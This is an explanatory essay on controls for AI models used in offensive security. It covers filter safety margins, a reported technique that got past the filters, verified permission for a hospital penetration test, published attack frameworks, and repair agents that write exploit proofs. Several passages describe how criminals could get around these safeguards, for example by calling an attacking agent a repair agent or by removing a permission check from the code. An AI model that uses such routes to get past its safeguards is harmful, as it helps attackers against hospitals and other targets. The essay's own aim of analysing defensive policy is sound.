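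Anthropic deliberately sets the filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" causes many of these false alarms, but it makes the filters less likely to miss a harmful request. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming work. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and isn't the share of attackers the filter catches. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so users can often still get help after a false alarm.

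### A hospital's hired tester

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to test its network, and the firm wants to use an AI agent. Applying the same rules to every user fails here. Strict rules, such as Fable 5's public filters, make the model refuse the whole job, while loose rules let it give the same help to a criminal attacking the hospital. The model's developer needs more than the firm's own statement to tell it apart from the criminal.

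A single set of rules requiring verified permission handles this case well, if someone verifies the target as well as the tester. The hospital could confirm the network addresses and dates directly to the developer, which would stop an approved firm from attacking a different hospital. To limit delays to urgent work, the developer could vet the firm once, in advance, and the hospital could confirm each test in minutes.

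A system owner's permission shouldn't be enough to allow every test. Linder and colleagues put tampering with a hospital's backup power in their highest risk category because people could die. The hospital's permission doesn't reduce that danger, so a tester should try such an attack on a copy of the system.

Any regime that can grant access can also withdraw it. In Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos says that Fable 5's suspension did limited damage because the model was a week old and few companies depended on it yet. He compares the episode with the grounding of an aircraft, where the manufacturer knows which rule applies and what it must fix. A hospital that depends on an agent for its defence needs the same predictability. Written standards and a tested backup model would each provide some of it.

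### A framework published free online

A framework that anyone can download gives everyone the same access, regardless of the law. Nobody checks who the users are, and the developer can't give defenders access first. The developer could add a step that requires proof of permission, but anyone who can edit the code can remove that step.

Bratus and colleagues' objection applies strongly to a government ban on publication, because researchers share knowledge by exchanging tools that find flaws and generate exploits. A ban would stop researchers who obey the law, but criminals would keep trading copies. A short delay would do less harm. The developer could give a new framework to known red teams and the makers of security software a few weeks before publishing it, so that they could learn to recognise its traffic. This would be differential access on a small scale, and it would work only if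 nobody leaked the code.

Common controls can still reach supervised models and the companies that host open-weight ones, but not a criminal who runs everything on private hardware. The case for common controls is weakest for that criminal, but separate rules for attack and defence would not reach them either.

### A repair agent that writes proofs

A repair agent often needs a working proof of a flaw to test its patch, and Amazon's report raised concern about the ability to produce such proofs. Stamos told Axios that they can give an intruder a blueprint but also help security teams understand how to protect their systems. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Moussouris thinks no fix would remove the behaviour without making the model less useful to defenders.

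A rule based on purpose would allow the proof because the agent's job is repair, but a criminal could get the same permission by calling an attacking agent a repair agent. A rule that banned all proofs would leave more bad patches undetected. A rule based on actions could avoid both problems by letting the agent build and run the proof inside an isolated copy of the software, with no route to outside systems. Linder and colleagues suggest treating advice separately from carrying out an action and allowing partial answers, both of which would help. A partial answer here could be a proof that only crashes the program.

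A criminal could still submit open-source code and pose as its maintainer. The service could give unverified users only the patch and the test result, and keep the proof for maintainers whose identity it has checked. Even then, the patch could reveal the flaw, so the maintainer would need to release the patch quickly.
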